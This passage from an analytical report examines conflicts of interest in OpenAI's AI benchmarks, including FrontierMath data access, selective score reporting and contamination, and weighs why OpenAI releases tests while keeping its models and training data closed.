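| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, so there is no sign that access helped. The held-out problems may be easier, though, which could hide a small advantage. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the problems for which OpenAI had the solutions. The standard error of that gap is about 7.5 points, so Epoch is right that it isn't statistically significant. But a sample this small would often fail to detect a real ten-point advantage.

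Results from rival models would strengthen the check. Google's models, for instance, have not had access to either group of solutions, so the gap between their scores on the two groups would show how much the groups differ in difficulty. If an OpenAI model had a larger gap in favour of the exposed problems than several equally strong rivals, that would be evidence of an advantage.

Later scores make the question less pressing. OpenAI reported 98% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. By then Epoch had corrected the benchmark, removing seven Tier 4 problems and leaving 41 private ones. If the score covers all 41, Astra solved 40. At least 13 of the original 20 held-out problems remained, so Astra must then have solved at least 12 problems whose answers OpenAI did not have.

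### Why o3's score fell from 25% to 10%

These comparisons cannot settle how o3 got its original 25%, because OpenAI ran that test itself before the held-out set was finished. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that Epoch published its own results for the released o3 on 18 April 2025, with a score of about 10%. Romer had wrongly predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment.

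Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold or more computation than Epoch did, and notes that OpenAI's run covered 180 problems while Epoch's covered 290. The model had also changed. Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou of OpenAI as saying that the company had optimised the released version to be cheaper and more useful in general.

The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole drop. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. If the later set of 290 kept nearly all of those problems, those 45 solutions alone would have given o3 about 15%, but it scored 10%, or about 29 solved. Some of the difference would then have to come from the model, the scaffold, the computation or luck. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had disclosed in the December presentation that the result used "aggressive test-time compute settings". But someone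 who remembered only the 25% would have expected too much of the model they could use.

### What Epoch AI changed

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose sponsorship publicly. Its FrontierMath results pages now carry a notice that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch's *Funders* lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and others.

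One of these payments provided a small test of Epoch's independence, and evidently did not secure a flattering result. In 2025 xAI paid for an evaluation of its model Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and published a Tier 4 score of 2%, noting that connection errors had affected eight of the 48 problems.

OpenAI has remained a customer of Epoch AI and in 2026 paid it for an audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch released a corrected version in June. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. OpenAI was therefore paying to repair a test whose scores it had an interest in. The repairs don't seem to have put it in first place. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as the Tier 4 leader after the correction, at 88%, though this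 is an agency's blog post and so a weak source.

Epoch has also made its newer mathematics benchmark harder to report selectively. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt per problem and a budget of $300, and the code is public. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems under these rules, scoring 3%. Epoch then made many more attempts with larger budgets and other setups, which brought Astra's total to five. Reporting that total as the score would have raised it to 7%. Epoch lists the extra solutions separately and gives the cost of each run. The benchmark cost about $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

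### Who led when OpenAI released its own tests

If OpenAI designed or released tests only when they flattered its models, its models should have come first every time. They did not:

| Test | Best model at release | Developer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o1-preview | OpenAI | 42.7% correct |
| MLE-bench | o1-preview | OpenAI | Medals in 16.9% of attempts |
| SWE-Lancer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Just over 40% of earnings |
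| PaperBench, BasicAgent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 21.0% |
| PaperBench, IterativeAgent | o1 | OpenAI | 24.4% |
| HealthBench | o3 | OpenAI | 0.60 |
| GDPval | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 47.6% rated as good as or better than human work |
| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | OpenAI | 59.0 |

An Anthropic model scored highest on SWE-Lancer and GDPval, and on PaperBench with one of the two scaffolds. SWE-Lancer and GDPval measure paid work, which OpenAI wants businesses to buy its models for, so losing on them was awkward for the company. Publishing those results is good evidence against the simplest suspicion, that OpenAI reports only the tests its own models win.

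A rival's lead on an OpenAI benchmark doesn't rule out subtler bias, because a choice that favours OpenAI can shrink that lead without reversing it. On PaperBench, for example, the scaffold decided whether Claude or o1 came first, though OpenAI published both results. Nobody outside the company knows how many tests it built and never released, or which models led on them.

OpenAI's wins aren't evidence of bias, since its models were among the strongest of their time. HealthBench Professional raises the most concern because OpenAI released it together with the winning product, ChatGPT for Clinicians. It tests the tasks that product was designed to help with. The comparison was also uneven, because OpenAI's entry was a finished product that could search medical literature, while the rivals in the published chart were general models. ChatGPT for Clinicians beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 12 points,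 but GPT-5.4 on its own beat Claude by only 1.1 points. A buyer choosing between medical products would need results for the rivals' own medical products.

The Decoder raised the same conflict and reported OpenAI's defence that its models also rank first on two outside medical evaluations, Stanford's MedHELM and MedMarks. Those rankings support the view that the underlying models are good at medicine, but they provide little evidence about the 11 points that the product added. OpenAI released the benchmark openly, so a competitor can run its own product on it.

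### Filtering items by what OpenAI's models fail

OpenAI built several of its tests by keeping questions that its own models got wrong. As with the Evals registry, this tends to bias comparisons against OpenAI's models. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each solve 600 of 1,000 candidate questions, including 150 that the other fails. If A's developer keeps only the 400 questions that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 37.5% (150 of 400).

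Actual filters have a weaker effect, because a model that fails a question once may get it right the next time. Google researchers favoured questions that GPT-4o had failed when they built SimpleQA Verified, which is probably why GPT-4o scored lower on it.

Newer models from the same developer probably inherit some of the disadvantage, because they share training data and methods with the model used in the filter. But the filter also makes progress look faster than it is. If model A's successor were no better overall but failed different questions, as B does, it would score 37.5% where A scored zero. The old score of a model used to choose the questions is therefore a poor baseline for measuring improvement, and a company announcing a new model benefits from the comparison.

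The bias can favour a developer that removes questions instead of adding them. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it looked for faults only among tasks that o3 often failed. Deleting the faulty tasks it found would raise o3's score more than that of a rival that had solved many of them, and faulty tasks that only the rival failed would remain. OpenAI did not publish a trimmed version, so this didn't affect any official score. Anyone who repairs a benchmark can avoid the problem by examining the failures of several developers' models, along with a random sample of tasks that every model passed.

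### Partial results and private trials

OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified scores for some of its models on fewer than the full 500 tasks. When it announced GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it left out 23 tasks whose solutions would not run on its systems. GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the other 477, and OpenAI said the score would be 52.1% if the missing tasks were counted as failures.

The omission mattered more in August 2025, when OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 on 477 tasks. Anthropic had just reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500. GPT-5's score on the full set could have been between 71.5%, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, and 76.1%, if it solved them all. It needed to solve 16 of the 23 to stay ahead of Claude, and at its usual success rate it would have solved about 17. The omission therefore probably didn't inflate GPT-5's score, but it left unclear which model was better on the full set,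 even though a chart placing the two figures side by side made GPT-5 appear ahead.

A developer can also choose which version of a model to report. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test several versions privately on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one, and publish only the best result. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would typically be about two standard errors above their true level through luck alone.

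Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. A company with more of this data can learn more about what voters like. LMArena, the organisation behind the site, denied treating any company unfairly and argued that submitting more models for testing gives a developer no improper advantage. Equal access to private testing would answer the complaint about fairness between companies, but scores would still be biased upward if each company published only its best. Readers could allow for this bias if companies also published the number of versions they tested.

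### Retiring a test

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score on SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI abandoned the benchmark and told the industry to stop using it, so the decision can look self-serving. But OpenAI had helped to create the benchmark, and its audit showed that OpenAI had failed to remove bad tasks in 2024 and that its own GPT-5.2 had signs of contamination.

Withdrawing its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro was embarrassing for OpenAI in a different way, because it had endorsed the test so recently. OpenAI published the error rates from both its agents and its human engineers, and explained that the agents had been more conservative. When a developer has a motive for retiring a test, readers have reason to check the evidence, and in both cases OpenAI published enough for them to start checking.

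### Remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. For FrontierMath, a sentence naming the funder and stating what it could see would have prevented most of the anger in January 2025. The useful details to disclose about a score are the number of tasks, the scaffold, the effort setting, the number of attempts and the number of model versions tested. Such disclosures can be short, as OpenAI's footnote about the 23 missing tasks shows. But disclosure is mostly voluntary, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the AI industry is withholding key information. Even with disclosure, readers often can't tell how much a conflict matters without more data.

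Independent reruns give readers some data that doesn't come from the developer. Epoch's test of o3, for example, measured the model that people could use rather than the version OpenAI had demonstrated. A rerun is most informative when the tester changes one thing at a time. Epoch's run differed from OpenAI's in the model version and the set of problems, and possibly also in scaffold and computation, so nobody could say how much each contributed to the difference in scores. Reruns also leave the test's design unchanged, so even a perfect rerun of HealthBench Professional would rely on OpenAI's decisions about which clinical tasks to include and what deserves points.

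An outside organization can prevent a developer from seeing held-out questions early if it keeps both the questions and the answers. However, held-out sets tend to be too small to detect modest advantages. For a model that scores around 50%, a five-point advantage on exposed questions would equal two standard errors only with about 800 questions in each group, and FrontierMath's two held-out sets have 53 and 20 problems. Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to its developer's servers, as Epoch did when it ran GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4 through the ordinary ChatGPT website. Some developers promise not to keep certain customers' data, but the tester has to trust them. Testers can avoid this problem with downloadable models by running them on servers the developer doesn't control. Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through a separate hosting company for data security, so DeepSeek never received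 the questions.

Third-party evaluators can combine these remedies, but they depend on developers too. Epoch needed OpenAI's cooperation to test GPT-5.4 before its release, and companies choose who gets early access. Evaluators also need money. Epoch's list of funders gives amounts for large donations but not for its work for AI companies, so readers can't calculate how much of its income comes from OpenAI. One commenter on the LessWrong post put the cost of FrontierMath at roughly $400,000 to $2 million. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $8.5 million in April 2025 alone, which suggests Epoch could afford to lose OpenAI as a customer. Publishing the contract amounts would settle the question, as would requiring developers to pay into a common fund that chooses their evaluators.

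## Why OpenAI released tests while keeping models and training data closed

OpenAI has mostly kept its models and training data closed since 14 March 2023, when it announced GPT-4 and released Evals. Inspecting them would let outsiders settle many of the doubts about the tests that OpenAI both writes and reports results for.

### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) only briefly describes how the company built the model. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the usual design for language models. OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data to predict the next piece of text, then used people's feedback on its replies to adjust its behaviour. OpenAI left out the model's size, the rest of its architecture, the hardware, the amount of computation, the make-up of the data and the details of the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications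 of large-scale models like GPT-4".

OpenAI also limited what its published training results revealed. It reported predicting GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But the chart gives computation as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see that the prediction worked without learning how much computation GPT-4 took. OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details with third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It did not name the third parties there or give a date.

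Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, reported that Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, gave competition as the main reason, since OpenAI didn't want rivals to copy its achievement quickly. Sutskever expected safety to become an important reason later, when models could do serious harm. He put more weight on safety in an interview with The Verge, quoted in timboucher.ca's *Incoming hot take on this Verge article*. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He thought it made no sense to open-source a technology that would one day be extremely powerful.

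Competition and safety justify different kinds of secrecy. A company worried about competition would hide anything a rival could copy, including its method for cleaning data, while one worried about safety would hide whatever could help someone build or misuse a dangerous model. Safety concerns may not justify hiding the list of websites in a model's training data.

### The gpt-oss exception

In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek succeeded with downloadable models, a Reddit user asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the company would publish research and release model weights, the numerical parameters a model learns in training. According to VICE, Altman answered that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, but that not everyone at the company agreed and it wasn't the highest priority. The Decoder reports that his colleague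 Kevin Weil wanted to balance users' interests against the risk that competitors would reverse-engineer OpenAI's technology.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2, as Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reported. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives many of the details that the company had withheld for GPT-4:

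| | GPT-4 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Closed | Downloadable under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Size | Withheld | 116.8 billion parameters |
| Architecture | A Transformer | A Transformer with 36 layers, each with 128 "experts" |
| Training computation | Withheld | 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips |
| Training data | Public and licensed data | Trillions of tokens of text, mainly science, coding and general knowledge |
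| Later training | Human feedback | Reinforcement learning similar to o3's |

An expert is a part of the network that the model uses only for some inputs, and a component called the router chooses which experts to use. According to the model card, the larger model uses four of 128 experts for each token, and a standard linear router picks them. Goldman reported instead that the model used 12 of 64 experts at a time and that OpenAI had not described the router, so the article makes the architecture seem less open than it is.

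OpenAI kept the training data closed and did not list its sources. It described the data in a few sentences, mentioning a filter for hazardous biological knowledge and a cutoff date of June 2024. The European Open Source AI Index, which assesses models component by component, has separate entries for weights and data because a developer can release one without the other.

Goldman also reports that the analyst Dylan Patel thinks OpenAI used only publicly known components so that it could release a useful model without giving away its own inventions. The architecture in the model card fits this view. But OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) says the training used techniques informed by o3 and the company's other leading models. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of those techniques but no full description of them. OpenAI seems to have withheld what would help a rival reproduce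 its best models, which would explain why it released tests and a mid-sized model.

OpenAI also argued that this release was safe. Once someone downloads a model, OpenAI can't revoke it or add protections, and an attacker can train it further so that it stops refusing harmful requests. OpenAI therefore trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that they stayed below the "High" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, and kept them private. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the dangerous version.

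### Evaluations OpenAI reports but doesn't release

OpenAI publishes results from many tests that outsiders can't run. The GPT-4 report has an early example. OpenAI took 5,214 prompts from ChatGPT and its API and had people compare the replies, and they preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of the prompts. Other examples come from system cards and announcements:

| Evaluation | What it measures | Why OpenAI might keep it private |
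|---|---|---|
| OpenAI PRs | Engineering work on the company's own code | Trade secrets |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Problems from the company's own research | Trade secrets |
| Research-task success rates | How often agents finish internal research work | Trade secrets |
| GDPval v2 | Long assignments in consulting, finance and design | Contamination, clients' files |
| LifeVal | Everyday tasks with personal context | Contamination, privacy |

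The reasons in the last column are inferences, though there is slightly more evidence for LifeSciBench. An anonymous commenter on Slashdot's *OpenAI Announces Benchmarks for AI Life Sciences Research* gave OpenAI's reasons for withholding the questions as "safety and licensing", but doubted the safety reason. The comment is weak evidence, but licensing is plausible because OpenAI notes that many tasks come with supporting data files.

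Some of these private results bear on important questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 25% for writing the code that runs finished models to 79% for monitoring training runs. Outsiders can't inspect the tasks, so they can't tell whether the October tasks were as hard as those in March.

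OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) likewise cites additional evaluations for the judgment that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. Publishing a complete test for this ability could help attackers, especially if the test included working exploits.

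### The reasons OpenAI has given

OpenAI said it released Evals to find failures, and TechBriefly quotes its hope that the project would "share and crowdsource benchmarks" covering as many kinds of failure as possible. Its rules for contributors also asked for tasks that GPT-4 got wrong. More than 400 people took part, but the code last changed in December 2024, and OpenAI later hired or recruited experts to write its main test sets. Crowdsourcing therefore explains the 2023 release much better than the later ones.

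OpenAI released simple-evals to be transparent about the scores it published with new models. The library only partly served that aim. It included code for some standard tests but never for the internal tests in OpenAI's system cards, and OpenAI stopped adding models and results in July 2025.

OpenAI wanted a shared standard for health, which requires a test that competitors can run in full, so it released all of HealthBench's conversations, criteria and grading code. It kept hosting that code after it stopped updating simple-evals, and it released MentalHealthBench openly in 2026. However, HealthBench relies on GPT-4.1 as its grader, and developers can't share a standard for long if each has to choose its own replacement once OpenAI retires that model.

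Tracking dangerous capabilities is a good reason to build SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench and PaperBench, but OpenAI could have tracked its own models with private copies. Publishing the tests lets other developers measure their models in the same way and lets the public see how far the technology has come, an argument Chan and colleagues made for MLE-bench. The argument is weaker for biology and cybersecurity, where a detailed test could reveal dangerous methods.

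### Other explanations

OpenAI may also have had reasons that it didn't announce. Its internal discussions are mostly undocumented, so the explanations below are inferences except where a source is named. They lead to different expectations about the releases:

| Explanation | Which tests | When | How completely | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests give rivals little they can use | Those without company code or methods | At any time | In full | Unimportant |
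| Contributions supply useful data | Those open to submissions | While OpenAI needs more examples of failures | Enough for people to contribute | Steady review of submissions |
| Authorship shapes what counts as progress | Fields where OpenAI sells or leads | Before a rival's test becomes standard | In full, so that rivals report scores | Good while the test suits OpenAI |
| Releases earn credit | Subjects that outsiders care about | With launches or after criticism | Enough to be called open | Weaker once attention fades |
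| Staff want to publish | Whatever research teams work on | When a paper is ready | Enough for other researchers to use | Weaker once authors move on |

Publishing a test gives competitors little to copy. They can learn from the SimpleQA questions what OpenAI wants a model to remember, but not how to train one that remembers it. Publishing a training method could save them months of work. This explains why OpenAI would release tests made from web trivia or old freelance jobs but withhold those built from its own code. It is also consistent with gpt-oss, for which OpenAI released the model weights but not the training data.

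But good tests have some commercial value. A developer can train a model by having it answer health questions, grading the replies against a rubric and rewarding the ones that score well. HealthBench gave every rival tens of thousands of criteria from physicians that could be used this way. OpenAI also keeps LifeVal private, although a task about finding childcare contains no secrets about AI. The low risk of copying explains why OpenAI could release many tests, but the company still needed a reason to do the work of publishing them.

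OpenAI's interest in getting useful data from outsiders is partly documented. When Altman announced Evals, he said OpenAI was opening it "to allow anyone to help improve our models", and the terms let the company use contributions to improve its products. Volunteers could supply hard examples from fields unfamiliar to OpenAI's staff, already in a format that a program could score.

OpenAI also had a far larger source of examples. Ryan Lowe, who worked on alignment at the company, told Kahn that it had used feedback from ChatGPT users to refine GPT-4. A few hundred volunteers could add few examples by comparison, though theirs came with reference answers. The explanation also doesn't fit the finished benchmarks, because simple-evals accepted no new evals, and OpenAI gave away questions that it had paid people to write. Outsiders did help by finding faults, as Google's researchers did in SimpleQA.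 But OpenAI has postponed the repairs to MLE-bench so that new scores remain comparable with old ones, which suggests that getting such corrections wasn't its main reason for releasing the tests.

Developers compete on the tests that customers and journalists watch, so the company that writes those tests can influence what counts as progress and what its rivals work on. OpenAI gained this influence with SWE-bench Verified. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI described the benchmark as a standard metric in announcements of leading models and asked other developers to stop reporting it. The subjects of OpenAI's later tests also match its markets, which include programmers, office workers, doctors and people who use ChatGPT at home.

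The influence of OpenAI's tests doesn't prove that OpenAI sought it, and much of the evidence suggests otherwise. Anthropic's models led on SWE-Lancer and GDPval when those tests were released. OpenAI built several tests by keeping questions that its own models failed, which tends to favour rivals. Competitors also can't run LifeVal, whereas a company trying to control the standard would want them to report scores on it.

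Releasing tests could earn OpenAI credit with outsiders and let it answer critics of its secrecy without opening a model. Kahn quotes one such critic, Ben Schmidt, a vice president at Nomic AI, who tweeted about the GPT-4 report that people could "call it shut on 'Open' AI". A free test also gives academics something to work with, shows regulators that OpenAI measures its models, and gives hospitals evidence to consider before they buy.

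The timing fits the explanation that OpenAI releases tests to earn credit, since it released Evals with GPT-4 and HealthBench Professional with ChatGPT for Clinicians. OpenAI has also often put less effort into maintaining tests than into launching them, which fits too. But new models and products need new tests, so the two would often appear together anyway. The explanation is also hard to refute because almost any release can earn credit, including an audit that embarrasses the company.

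OpenAI may have released tests partly because its researchers want to publish. Researchers build their reputations partly on papers, and a benchmark paper can describe months of work without revealing how OpenAI trains its models. SimpleQA, MLE-bench, SWE-Lancer and PaperBench all came with papers by named researchers. That motive would explain why the benchmarks cover varied subjects and why their code changes little after publication. Altman's remark on Reddit shows that people at OpenAI disagreed about openness, but it is weak evidence about tests because he was answering a question about weights and research. Staff also built LifeVal and GDPval v2, which OpenAI kept internal, so their wish to publish can't be what decides whether a test is released.

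OpenAI's limited maintenance of its tests counts most against the data and standard-setting explanations, since both give it a reason to keep them up to date. It is consistent with a company that lost little by releasing tests and gained some credit or staff goodwill. Public evidence isn't enough to tell whether credit or goodwill was the motive, because either would lead to a well-presented paper followed by little maintenance.

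### What outsiders can verify

Suppose OpenAI reports that a new model scores 80% on a public test. An outsider can download the questions, send them to the model through the API and grade the replies with the published code. If the rerun also gives about 80%, OpenAI didn't invent the score, and customers can get the same performance. A company that expects others to run this check has a reason to report carefully.

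The rerun can't show how the model came to score 80%. If it remembers the answers to a share e of the questions from training, and those questions are as hard as the rest, a measured score S implies an underlying score of

s = (S − e) / (1 − e)

If a model scores 80% on a test and correctly answers every question it saw in training, its score on the remaining questions is 80% if it saw none of the test, 75% if it saw 20%, and 60% if it saw half. An outsider can measure only the overall score. Asking the model to recite a question or its answer can reveal some exposure, but doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much of the test it saw.

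OpenAI can check its training data directly, and did so for GPT-4, but people outside the company could not have used the API to confirm what it reported. It found that the model had seen a minority of the exam questions, so it also scored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores. Parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, had accidentally entered the training data, so OpenAI left that benchmark out of its results. It also disclosed that it had deliberately trained GPT-4 on part of the training set for GSM-8K, a school mathematics test on which the model scored 92%.

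Outsiders can't test a model version that OpenAI never releases. OpenAI reported a score of 25% for o3 on FrontierMath using an earlier version than the one Epoch AI tested, which scored about 10%. If OpenAI uses a private scaffold or more computation than the API allows, a lower score in a rerun could come from the difference in setup and would not show that the original score was false.

Outsiders have much more control over gpt-oss. They can keep the exact weights, run them without sending questions to OpenAI, and choose the effort level. The scores OpenAI published for the larger model at all three levels range from 47.9% to 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified and from 53.0% to 57.6% on HealthBench. OpenAI declined to compare the models with Chinese ones such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, and told reporters it would leave this to others, who could do it because the weights were public.

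Even OpenAI's open-weight models come without their training data, so outsiders cannot be sure whether it included a given test. They can measure the probability a model assigns to the test's text, as the MLE-bench team did with GPT-4o, but a high probability may only mean that the text is predictable. The blog post *OpenAI Open-Weight Models* argues for this reason that downloadable weights alone do not make a model open in the scientific sense, which would also require the data, the filtering decisions and the details of the evaluations.

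### Selective openness and its defenders

Critics argued that OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 left the public dependent on the company's word. A commentary on downes.ca objected that nobody could know whether the model was reliable or safe, or whether OpenAI had obtained the training data legally. It attributed the secrecy more to business than to safety, which matches what Sutskever told Kahn. The Verge's article, excerpted on downes.ca, reported another complaint, that secrecy makes it harder for others to develop safeguards. The post on timboucher.ca argued that if AI will be too powerful for ordinary people to hold, as Sutskever's safety argument assumes, that is also a reason not to leave it under the control of a for-profit company.

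Defenders reply that a developer can't take back a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, whereas a test of factual recall or medical advice gives an attacker very little. This argument has grown stronger as models have improved. If Astra were downloadable, attackers could remove the safeguards from a model that OpenAI considers critically capable in cybersecurity. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, defended gpt-oss to Goldman on commercial grounds. He said OpenAI wanted to be useful to the public without endangering its business, and he considered a model with no proprietary secrets the best compromise.

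The safety defence is convincing for the weights of the most capable models and for some details of how to train them. It is much weaker for information about which benchmarks were in a model's training data, which would help readers interpret its scores and would barely help an attacker. OpenAI published some of this information for GPT-4 in the same report where it declined to describe how it had built the training data set.
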